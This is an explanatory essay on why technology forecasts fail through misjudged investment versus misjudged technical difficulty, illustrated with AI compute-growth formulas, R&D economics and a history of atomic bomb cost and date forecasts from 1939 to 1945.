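# Technology forecasts that go wrong on investment rather than technical difficulty

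## Two ways to misjudge when a technology will arrive

A technology forecast is an estimate of when people will first be able to do a specific thing, such as set off a nuclear explosion, land on the Moon or build a machine that can do most intellectual work. Forecasters often publish only a date, but the date depends on how much investment the goal requires and on how much people will invest, and how quickly. A forecaster who judges one of these well can still miss the date by misjudging the other.

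A goal's technical difficulty is the amount of computing, labour, material and discovery it requires, and it is the same whoever pays. The supply of resources depends on mobilisation, which is the commitment of money, people and materials to a goal by a state or an industry. A forecaster makes an investment error by misjudging how many resources people will commit, rather than how many the goal needs. The best-known examples involve a surge, which is a rise in investment well above its previous trend within a few years, but the term also covers forecasts that count on money that never comes.

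According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power a dollar bought hardly changed until the middle of 2024, so most of the jump in 2023 must have come from buyers spending more.

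### Investment errors and cost overruns

Suppose an engineer estimates that a tunnel will take 10,000 worker-years to dig, expects the government to employ 500 people on it, and so forecasts that it will open in 20 years. If the government employs 2,000 people instead, and the work divides neatly among them (it often does not), the tunnel opens after five years. The engineer estimated the digging correctly but made an investment error by misjudging how many people the government would employ. If the government employs 500 people as expected, but the rock is harder than it looked and the digging takes 20,000 worker-years, the tunnel opens after 40 years at twice the estimated cost. In that case, the engineer misjudged the technical difficulty.

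The hard-rock tunnel is a case of cost overrun, but someone glancing at the accounts could confuse it with a surge, since both involve spending more than forecast. The government that hired 2,000 people spent four times as much each year as the engineer expected, which brought the completion date forward and left the total unchanged. The government with the hard rock spent the expected amount each year, but the work took twice as long, so the total doubled.

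Anyone who treated all spending above forecast as a sign of mobilisation would wrongly count many roads and dams whose planners had underestimated the work, for whatever reason. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public investment projects in 104 countries, from 1927 to 2013, and compares each project's actual cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. The average overrun, adjusted for inflation, was 24 per cent for roads, 40 per cent for rail and 85 per cent for dams. Planners did not overestimate costs on average for any of the eight types of project, and their estimates did not improve over the period. Flyvbjerg and Bester interpret this as bias, since random mistakes would fall on both sides of the estimate.

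Flyvbjerg and Bester use the decision to build as their baseline. By then a sponsor has already agreed to pay, which is what an investment forecaster has to predict. As they acknowledge, their data exclude projects that were proposed but never funded. Their figures are therefore good evidence about how forecasters misjudge difficulty, but weak evidence about how they misjudge whether sponsors will commit money.

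Some extra spending fits neither description. *Megaprojects and Risk*, a book on large transport projects, examines two Scandinavian sea crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links. It counts design changes that politicians had approved, for instance to protect the environment, as part of the overrun, and the links' management objected. The book follows the international standard, which compares actual cost with the estimate at the decision to build. That rule is sensible for auditing a budget but less helpful for judging a forecast of a date, because the politicians had changed the project that the forecast described.

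### Why money can buy training computation

A government can buy digging by the hour but not a new idea in physics, and for much of the history of technology the hard part of a forecast was guessing when the ideas would come. Modern AI is closer to digging than one might expect. An AI model is the product of a training run, a single computation in which a program adjusts itself until it is good at predicting a very large body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, describes the field's many other techniques as mostly ways to harness the intelligence that comes from this one process. Researchers have found that performance improves in a fairly regular way as a training run uses more arithmetic operations, and a developer can get more operations by buying or renting more chips and running them for longer.

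Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the chain from money to results as two steps. Price-performance, the amount of computation that one dollar buys, turns an investment into a number of operations. The efficiency of the algorithms then turns operations into performance:

performance = f_algorithms( f_hardware( dollars ) )

Both functions improve with time. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues add that a large training run requires sufficient data and talented engineers as well as computing.

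Computing also appeals to forecasters because they can count it. Data and algorithms have no standard unit, as Epoch AI points out in a guide to a widely read 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, while anyone can compare two training runs by their number of operations. Epoch AI also notes that many successful algorithms were decades old before researchers had the computing to make them competitive. Cotra therefore estimates how much computation a transformative AI model would need with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford it. The second estimate depends partly on willingness to spend, meaning the most that a developer will pay for the computing in one training run. A forecaster who gets that amount wrong will get the date wrong even with a perfect estimate of the computation required.

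### A formula for the wait

The remaining factor is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If new methods halve the requirement, a developer benefits as much as from doubling the computing budget. Forecasters therefore multiply the computation in a training run by the gains from algorithmic progress and call the result effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) already combined the terms this way. It split the growth in computing into better hardware and more money, then multiplied by algorithmic gains. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute is a simplification.

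Suppose that effective compute must grow by a factor G before the goal comes within reach. Each year developers multiply their spending by s, a dollar buys p times as much computation, and better algorithms make each operation worth a times as much. After t years the supply has grown by a factor of (s·p·a)^t. Setting this equal to G and taking logarithms gives the wait:

t = ln G / ln(s·p·a)

Recent figures from Epoch AI allow a rough check on the first two terms. The cost of the largest training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has been rising 1.49-fold. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2-fold yearly growth, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI measures in training computation.

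Now take a gap of G = 10,000 and let price-performance improve by a factor of p = 1.4 a year. A forecaster expects spending to grow by 10 per cent a year (s = 1.1), and it in fact grows by 70 per cent (s = 1.7). How much this mistake matters depends on the pace of algorithmic progress:

| Algorithmic progress (a) | Forecast wait, s = 1.1 | Actual wait, s = 1.7 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 13.3 years | 8.2 years | 5.1 years |
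| 2 | 8.2 years | 5.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 6.0 years | 4.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 3.4 years | 2.9 years | 0.5 years |

The same misjudgement of spending costs five years in the top row and six months in the bottom one. A spending error matters most when the other terms are slow, because spending then does most of the work of closing the gap. The algebra puts it more exactly. The error in years is

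ln G × ln(s_true / s_forecast) / (r_forecast × r_true)

where each r is the logarithm of the corresponding product s·p·a. Faster algorithmic progress raises both of the rates in the denominator, so the error shrinks faster than the wait does.

The values of a in the table reflect real disagreement among sources. Cotra's forecast assumed progress of about 30 per cent a year, or a = 1.3, while later measurements put it near 3, according to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3, based on how fast the price of a given level of performance fell among openly available models, after removing the effect of falling hardware prices. *GATE* cites a finding that the computation required halves roughly every eight months, or a = 2.8. The highest central estimate is from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published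 in Epoch AI's opinion newsletter Gradient Updates, which gives a best guess of 10 with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. If the true figure is near 10, modest errors about spending hardly change the predicted date.

Large errors in forecasting spending growth still matter. Spending on the biggest training runs has lately been growing much faster than the 70 per cent in the example. At Epoch AI's rates for cost and price-performance, with a = 3, the 10,000-fold gap closes in 3.3 years. A forecaster who had every other number right but expected spending to grow by 10 per cent a year would have predicted 5.8 years.

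Mistakes about difficulty affect the forecast differently, because the formula uses only the logarithm of G. Suppose the forecaster had the right figure for spending, with slow algorithmic progress (a = 1.3), but thought the gap was 100,000 when it was 10,000. The forecast would be 10.2 years instead of 8.2. This tenfold mistake adds two years, less than half the error caused by the mistake about spending growth. But estimates of difficulty can be wrong by far more than a factor of ten, so difficulty is not necessarily the lesser problem. The possible requirements in Cotra's forecast ran from about 10^28 operations to about 10^41, and thirteen factors of ten at two years each come to 26 years.

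The formula also assumes that the rates stay constant and do not affect one another, and neither assumption is safe. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's record of how badly 13 of its models predict a fixed set of unseen data. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecast that assumed the earlier rate would continue would have missed this change. As for independence, Epoch AI's Gradient Updates describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in small training runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore result from spending more. Investment can also respond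 to technical progress, which makes it endogenous, and then nobody can forecast the two separately.

### Telling the two errors apart

A failed forecast is an investment error if the forecasters judged the technical difficulty correctly but people committed more or fewer resources than the forecasters expected. If the forecasters expected roughly the right resources but the work was harder or easier than they thought, the error was technical, regardless of how much money was spent.

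Under this test, G, a and p belong to difficulty, and only s concerns commitment. Cotra counts algorithmic progress under affordability, but a belongs to difficulty because a better algorithm lowers the computation that the goal requires, whoever pays for it. The same is true of p, because a forecaster who misjudges it is wrong about the chips, not about the size of anyone's budget. Cotra's forecast therefore looks more like a technical error than an investment error. According to Astral Codex Ten, it came close on willingness to spend and on the price of computation, but it went badly wrong on algorithmic progress and gave a date about twenty years too late.

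Many forecasts contain mistakes of both kinds, and dividing the blame between them is not straightforward. A forecaster who assumed s = 1.1 for spending and a = 1.3 for algorithms, when the true values were 1.7 and 3, would have predicted a wait of 13.3 years instead of 4.7, an error of 8.6 years. Correcting the spending figure first removes 5.1 of those years, or 60 per cent. Correcting the algorithmic figure first leaves only 1.3 years for spending to explain, or 16 per cent. Both calculations are correct, so a claim that spending caused a particular share of an error means little until one knows which figure was corrected first.

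The test also requires a record of what forecasters believed about each term, which a date alone does not provide. Two mistakes can even cancel out and leave a date that looks like good judgement. A 2022 forecasting tournament used a better method. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, and 89 experts in subjects related to existential risk. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that they answered separate questions about hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency, so each answer can be checked against events to find out which one was wrong.

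## What extra money can and cannot speed up

The imaginary tunnel opened early at no extra cost only because the digging could be divided neatly among the workers. Development work rarely divides so well, so a sponsor who wants a result sooner usually has to pay more in total, and beyond some point more money doesn't speed up the work at all. How much time extra funding saves therefore depends on the kind of work it pays for.

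### The price of finishing sooner

Economists call this relation the time-cost trade-off. Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer described it in a 1962 book on weapons development, expanding on a suggestion they had heard at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) explains why finishing sooner costs more. Each additional engineer contributes less than the one before. Teams that overlap their tests start later ones before learning all they could from earlier ones. And a sponsor who does not know which design will work may have to pay for several at once. A project that accepts these costs to finish sooner is a crash programme.

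General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told Scherer that there was no trade-off between speed and cost, because the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer thought he had overheads in mind, which continue for longer on a slow project. Both men could be right, since speeding up a slow project may save money even if it costs more to speed up one that is already fast.

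The trade-off between time and cost is hard to measure because nobody runs the same project twice at different speeds. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) used data on 29 product innovations to estimate how quickly firms should have completed them to earn the most profit. Their answer depended on managers' own estimates. In a companion chapter, *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, they wrote that economists had little or no information on such questions outside a few areas.

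Comparing different projects does not solve the problem, because hard projects tend to be both slow and expensive. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) of RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, compared early and late estimates of production cost for 22 American weapon systems. Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for inflation and the number of units built. One found that estimates rose on average to 2.4 times the early figure, and the other found 3.2 times. The ten systems with available dates took on average 1.5 times as long as predicted, a delay of two years. Simply plotting cost against time would therefore suggest that money slows projects down.

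Sponsors sometimes delay a programme by spending less than they had planned. Marshall and Meckling report in a footnote that this was rare and happened in none of the ten programmes, so the delays in those ten were not investment errors. Contractors had reasons to promise too much, and the work was often harder than expected. Cost estimates rose most for the systems that attempted the largest technical advances. But Marshall and Meckling's study, like Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, covers only projects that sponsors had already chosen to fund.

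Marshall and Meckling also complain that engineers call a proposal "technically feasible" without giving a cost or a date. Almost anything physics permits is eventually feasible at some price.

### Diminishing returns to research effort

For research, economists often summarise the trade-off in a single exponent. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised economies contradicted models in which more research produces faster growth. He used productivity growth as a stand-in for the growth of knowledge, according to Abdih and Joutz (2006), and counted the scientists and engineers engaged in research and development. In a later account of growth theory, Jones writes the production of ideas as

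new ideas per year = ν × H^λ × A^φ

where H is research effort, A is the existing stock of knowledge and ν is a constant. If λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. Jones expects λ to be below 1 because some researchers will duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, φ, covers the effect of past discoveries, which can give researchers better tools or leave them with only the harder problems. Disappointing growth could come from either exponent, so the 1995 comparison does not by itself give a value for λ.

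Suppose that a goal needs a fixed amount of research, that A changes little along the way, and that a dollar always buys the same effort. Research speed is then proportional to S^λ, where S is yearly spending, and the time to completion is proportional to 1/S^λ. Halving the time requires 2^(1/λ) times the yearly spending. The spending lasts half as long, so the total cost is multiplied by half that factor. With λ = 0.5, the sponsor pays four times as much each year and twice as much altogether.

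| λ | Yearly spending needed to halve the time | Total cost | Length of a ten-year project at ten times the yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | 1.0 year |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 3.2 years |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 16 times | 6.3 years |

As the last column shows, a forecaster who failed to foresee a tenfold surge would be wrong by more than eight years if λ were 0.75, but by less than four if it were 0.2.

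Economists' estimates of λ span most of that range. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, derived a rough lower bound of 0.5 from American data. In their model, λ equals the rate of return on research times research spending's share of output, divided by productivity growth. They used cautious values of 30 per cent for the return and 2.2 per cent for the share, with productivity growth of 1.25 per cent, to get 0.53. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, at which a hundredfold increase in effort speeds research up about thirtyfold. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many published estimates and found an average of only about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias.

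Much of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure effort and ideas. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) lists some studies that measure effort in dollars and others that count researchers, and some that measure ideas by patents and others by productivity. Sequeira and Neves find higher values when studies measure research by labour. Jones and Williams distrust an earlier estimate of about 0.2 because it relied on patents, whose numbers showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. Some of the apparent duplication may instead reflect a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites work that attributes about half of it to this fall, which a sponsor who has to hire quickly would also face.

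A value of 0.5 is therefore a convenient illustration rather than a measurement. It also describes whole economies, where rival firms duplicate work as they race for the same patent. A single project with one director can avoid some of that duplication by assigning different tasks to different teams.

### Why computing responds better to money

Chips are closer to the top row of the table because a second thousand chips do not duplicate the work of the first thousand, whereas two rival laboratories might duplicate each other's. Doubling the budget for a training run buys about twice as many operations, so the earlier formula for the wait could use growth in spending, s, without an exponent.

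Extra spending buys proportionally more chips only while suppliers can deliver them. If factories cannot make more chips this year, buyers who double their offers only double the price. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that shortages of power or capital, or slow economic growth, may constrain the future growth of computing. They also describe how other inputs can hold AI back. Researchers need computing for experiments as well as for the final training run, and if AI systems can do only some parts of research, a shortage of people may limit the rest. When another input is scarce, money spent on chips has less effect until the developer finds more of that input.

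If a goal mainly needs computing, a surge in spending on computing should bring its date forward more than the same percentage increase in spending on researchers. This advantage disappears if the goal depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Parallel paths and the steps that cannot be hurried

When nobody knows which design will work, a sponsor can save time by developing several at once, as the American government did with methods of enriching uranium during the Second World War. The economist Richard Nelson illustrated the method in 1961 with a fighter aircraft. In his example, a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The sponsor may build several prototypes and continue with the best.

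Scherer added the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. Nelson's assumptions give these averages:

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
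| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |

Building two prototypes at once takes less time and money than building one, because it reduces the chance of ending up with the expensive design. This supports General Schriever's position over part of the range. Further prototypes save less time and cost more. If the Air Force values each month saved at $1 million, building three at once is best.

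No number of prototypes can bring the time below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 of further work. The designs also need to differ, since five prototypes with the same mistake are no better than one. Scherer (1966) warns in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, a mathematical analysis without field data, that teams inside one organisation tend to follow the ideas its leaders favour.

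Extra money does little to shorten many of the delays in real projects. Builders must lay foundations before they install machinery, new specialists need training, and testing whether a part lasts two years takes two years unless the wear can be simulated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that even a vast amount of thinking by AI systems would not remove the need for physical experiments.

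Suppose that money cannot shorten three years of a ten-year project, and that λ is 0.5 for the other seven. Quadrupling yearly spending on the flexible work halves it to 3.5 years, so the whole project takes 6.5 years. Finishing in five would require doing the seven years of flexible work in two, which takes about twelve times the original yearly spending. A forecaster who correctly predicted the fourfold increase but assumed it would halve the whole project would be wrong about technical difficulty, because the fixed steps are part of the task.

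### Does money simply follow feasibility?

So far the argument has treated the size of the budget as separate from the difficulty of the work. A critic can object that sponsors do not choose budgets at random:

1. Sponsors commit large sums to a goal only when they believe that it is within reach.
2. They come to believe this because of technical progress, such as a successful experiment.
3. A forecaster who had foreseen the progress would therefore have foreseen the surge.
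4. So a forecaster who missed the surge had misjudged the technology, and the investment error was a technical error one step removed.

The opening premises are often true, and AI fits them well. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI raises economic output, which pays for more computing and data, and *GATE* also determines investment within its model. But the third step does not follow. Even if sponsors never fund goals that look impossible, they leave many feasible ones unfunded, so knowing that a goal has become feasible does not tell a forecaster how much they will spend. Sponsors can also misread the evidence, and then even a forecaster who understood the technology perfectly would predict the wrong budget.

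Scherer's 1966 paper contains a rule that helps to separate the two influences. A sponsor should keep adding approaches as long as the next one costs less than it is expected to gain. With N approaches, the expected gain from the last is

(1 − p)^(N−1) × p × B

where p is the chance that any one approach works and B is the value of success. The chance of success depends on the technology, while the value depends largely on the sponsor's circumstances. If each approach costs $1 million, the rule gives:

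| Chance that one approach works | Value of success | Approaches worth funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | 0 |
| 5% | $50 million | 18 |
| 10% | $50 million | 16 |
| 5% | $500 million | 63 |

The critic is right about the step from the first row to the second, where better odds lead the sponsor to fund 18 approaches instead of none. But once the project is worthwhile, doubling the odds slightly reduces the number of approaches, because the sponsor needs fewer attempts. Making success ten times as valuable raises the number to 63 with no change in the technology. The rule describes a well-informed sponsor searching among independent approaches, so it fits a weapons programme better than a training run, where a larger budget directly improves the result.

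War, rivalry and politics can change the value of success. A government at war will pay more for a weapon that might decide the outcome, and a new government may want something the last one did not. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which competing firms spend more on research than is best for society, partly by duplicating one another's work. The model shows that rivalry can increase research spending, but not how often this happens.

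Marshall and Meckling give a case from the 1950s, when the United States was developing long-range missiles with air-breathing engines. Soviet progress on nuclear warheads and ballistic missiles, together with America's own hydrogen warheads, greatly changed how useful the air-breathing missiles would be, though they were no harder to build than before. Technical progress on other weapons caused this change. But if a forecaster must foresee progress in every competing technology to avoid a "technical error", the term covers almost anything and no longer helps to explain why a forecast failed.

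Historians can test the two explanations by checking what happened just before a budget changed. If money arrived soon after an experiment, and officials' papers show that the result raised their estimate of the odds of success, the critic has the better case. If it arrived after an invasion or an election while the engineers' estimates stayed the same, the surge had another cause. Another test is to compare countries whose scientists knew much the same things but whose governments spent very different amounts. Under Scherer's rule, a sponsor who suddenly values success more should start paying for long shots it had rejected before, so historians can also check what the money bought.

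A rival's success is harder to interpret than a funding cut, because it can show that a goal is possible and make it more urgent at the same time. If a government withdraws money while its engineers are reporting good progress, improving feasibility cannot explain the decision.

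## Forecasts of the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

The scientists who doubted in 1939 that anyone could build an atomic bomb were mostly wrong about physics, and the committees that estimated its cost in 1941 and 1942 were mostly wrong about engineering. These forecasts only partly support the common account that the bomb came decades early because a government at war spent more on it than scientists had thought possible. A better example of an error about investment came after 1945, when Americans who already knew how to build a bomb tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have one.

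In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Each split, or fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A bomb needs at least a critical mass of material, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller piece. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and no chemical process can separate it from the slightly heavier uranium-238.

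The cost of a bomb therefore depended on the critical mass multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that scientists were at first so unsure of both numbers that they could not tell whether a bomb was practical.

### Bohr's factory

The best-known forecast of 1939 came from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was spending the first part of the year at Princeton. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as telling a group of colleagues, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." The quotation comes from a 1967 article by John Wheeler, who was in the group. Wheeler dated the conversation to 16 April in that article and to 16 March in another account. The more famous wording comes from the physicist Edward Teller, who recalled in a 1996 interview, *A negative influence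 by Bohr and working in secret*, that Bohr said they could not get the material unless they wanted to "turn the whole country into a factory". Teller placed the meeting at Stanford. Because Wheeler's article and Teller's interview date from 28 and 57 years after the events, the gist of Bohr's forecast is more reliable than the exact wording.

Bohr overestimated the difficulty of building an atomic bomb. Ord relates that Bohr later saw the American project and joked that he had been right, which would mean he had only failed to imagine that a government would pay for it. But at its peak the project used about 0.4 per cent of American output and 0.2 per cent of the workforce, a huge effort but far from the whole country. Others also overestimated the difficulty. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published a critical mass of 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected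 neutrons back into the uranium. Separating uranium-235 looked just as hopeless, because a single mass spectrometer would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram with the equipment of 1940.

In early 1940 Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that the usual arguments against a bomb had overlooked the possibility of using fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. They calculated a critical mass of a pound or two. They could not give a reliable figure for the cost of separating the uranium-235, but did not think it prohibitive. Their mass was much too low, since the bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about 51 kilograms of uranium-235, but the true requirement was still hundreds of times smaller than Perrin's estimate. Nobody's budget had changed, so the doubts of 1939 came mainly from a technical error.

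Those doubts probably obscured a second mistake, about funding. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought that if anyone built a bomb, it would be the next generation, and few of them saw the government as a source of money. In the letter he signed that August to warn President Roosevelt about uranium, Albert Einstein asked for an official contact and help finding private donors, but not for public funds. The government gave $6,000 for research in February 1940, which Badash and colleagues call a considerable sum. By the end of the war it had spent more than 300,000 times as much. Even a physicist who knew the critical mass in 1939 might have thought the bomb was decades away, because nobody seemed likely to pay for it.

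### Putting a price on the bomb

By 1941, committees were making the forecasts, and they gave dates and costs that can be checked. In May, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the physicist Arthur Compton reported that a bomb would take until 1945 at the earliest (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, was disappointed because he wanted to know whether uranium would matter in a war that America might soon enter.

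The British were more hopeful. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941), a group of scientists the government had asked to study the question, concluded that a bomb would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235. It estimated that a plant costing £5 million ($20 million at the wartime exchange rate) would make enough for three bombs a month. The chemical company ICI thought a plant could produce enough uranium-235 for one bomb before 1944, barring major unforeseen difficulties. The committee members wrote that they had begun with more scepticism than belief.

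Compton's panel reviewed the question again in November (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). It estimated a critical mass of between 2 and 100 kilograms, and a cost of $50 million to $100 million for a separation plant and about $30 million for everything else. It expected bombs within three or four years "if all possible effort is spent on the program". Bush told Roosevelt the following March that a bomb was possible in 1944. By December 1942, when he sent the President's advisers a *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942), he had become more cautious about both the date and the cost.

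| Date | Forecaster | Uranium-235 per bomb | Cost | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | 11 kg | $20 million (plant only) | End of 1943 |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg | $80 million to $130 million | Late 1944 to late 1945 |
| December 1942 | Bush | 15 to 25 kg | $400 million | Probably by mid-1945 |
| Outcome | | About 51 kg | About $2.2 billion | July 1945 |

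The American date forecasts were remarkably good, but every cost forecast was far too low. The physicists' uncertainty about the critical mass explains little of the gap in cost. The plant that the MAUD Committee priced at $20 million was to produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. According to Ord, the American plants were making enough for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months at the end of the war, or about 0.85 kilograms a day, and they had cost at least $870 million. The real plants therefore cost about 50 times as much per kilogram of daily output as the committee had expected. The larger mass of each bomb explains why the Americans got one bomb every two months instead of three a month, but not why the plants were so expensive.

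The Americans spent some of the $870 million to save time by building several kinds of plant at once. But even the plant for gaseous diffusion, the one method the MAUD Committee recommended, cost more than twenty times the committee's estimate. The British had made a technical error by underestimating the difficulty of separation, which also made their forecast date too early.

Bush's forecast was nearly right about the date, but his cost estimate was wrong by a factor of more than five. He saw an "extremely small" chance that production would begin before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945. Bush warned that nobody could yet estimate the cost even approximately. He said it had already risen since June because the bomb would need more material and because he did not think it safe to pursue fewer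 than three of the four production methods, though he had hoped to narrow them to one or two.

The project cost five times as much as Bush had estimated but did not finish late, because the government kept increasing its commitment as the work grew. In 1944 alone it spent more than twice Bush's estimate for the whole programme. If the President had held the project to $400 million, the money would probably have run out before the plants were finished. Bush had underestimated both the difficulty of the work and the resources his government would commit, and the two mistakes had roughly opposite effects on the schedule.

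He had protected himself by making the date conditional. He wrote that without the highest priority for materials and workers, it was "absolutely impossible" to predict when production could begin, and that delays might make the project pointless for the war. The Academy had attached a similar condition a year earlier. Both forecasts therefore described what an all-out effort might achieve without predicting how much the government would spend, since that decision was Roosevelt's.

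### The Manhattan Project

Major spending began in September 1942, when the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, in charge of the Manhattan Project. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three. Gosling puts the total by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion, while Ord counts $1.83 billion to the end of August 1945, or about 0.75 per cent of a year's national output. Either total was a small part of the war effort, with Ord's equal to nine days of American military spending.

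Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked in June 1944 at about 125,000, or nearly one in every thousand Americans. Workers left so often that about half a million people took part at some point. Most of the money went on construction, and only 8 per cent went on scientific work. More money could not easily have expanded the scientific work, because there were few first-rate physicists and other projects, such as radar, also needed them.

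Groves's engineers did not know which way of making bomb material would work, so they paid for several:

- **Gaseous diffusion** forces a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers in turn. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often.
- **Electromagnetic separation** sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more.
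- **Thermal diffusion** puts liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter molecules gather near the hot wall.
- **Plutonium production** avoids the separation of uranium altogether. A reactor turns some uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element that also explodes and that chemists can extract.

A fifth method, the centrifuge, spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards. The project's leaders cancelled it in November 1942 because the test machines kept breaking. They had dismissed thermal diffusion in 1940, but brought it back late in the war when they realised that each process worked best at a different stage of enrichment. They got much more from the plants by running them in series than they would have by choosing a single process.

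This was the most expensive use of the parallel-path strategy. The Army also overlapped steps that engineers normally take one after another. *Lessons of the Manhattan Project* (Norris, 2008) describes a new factory where workers had almost finished installing machines to make diffusion barriers when Groves chose a different design. The workers removed the machines and installed new ones.

The extra cost of electromagnetic separation is hard to classify. In December 1942 Bush planned to spend $10 million on a small plant, because his reviewers thought a full-sized one would need at least 22,000 separating units. He expected the plant to grow during construction, and electromagnetic separation ended up taking about a quarter of the whole budget. Some of that increase came from the difficulty of the process. But the planners also chose to build a far larger plant than the one they had priced,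 so comparing the two figures exaggerates how badly they misjudged the engineering.

By the last year of the war, the project could forecast some of its own results closely. The *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* gives about 1 August 1945 as the date when the first uranium bomb was expected to be ready, and the Air Forces dropped it on 6 August. Groves was less optimistic about the plutonium bomb, which needed a new way of squeezing the metal inwards with explosives, but his scientists tested that design in July. Some of the dates Groves gave were not forecasts, however. Norris quotes him as saying that he set completion dates he was sure his staff could not meet, so that nobody would ease up.

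### What released the money

The money came shortly after both technical progress and America's entry into the war. Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and the President told him to move quickly but not to go beyond research. The Academy's panel broadly confirmed the findings in November. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and Roosevelt approved Bush's plans on 19 January 1942. In May, project leaders recommended full production planning for four methods because they could not tell which was best.

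Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite, on 2 December 1942. This was the most famous experiment of the period, but it played little part in the decision to invest. Groves had told the chemical company DuPont to start designing the plutonium plant the day before. DuPont's managers had said that they could mass-produce plutonium by 1945 at best, and that they thought this unlikely. A peacetime sponsor would have waited for better odds. In terms of Scherer's rule, Roosevelt funded projects that were unlikely to succeed because he placed an enormous value on success.

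Comparing Britain with the United States separates the effects of knowledge and investment more clearly. In the summer of 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in the theory of a bomb, and the results they sent over helped convince the Americans to pursue one. But Britain was fighting for survival and could not afford the plants needed to make a bomb, so it did not test one until 1952, seven years after the United States.

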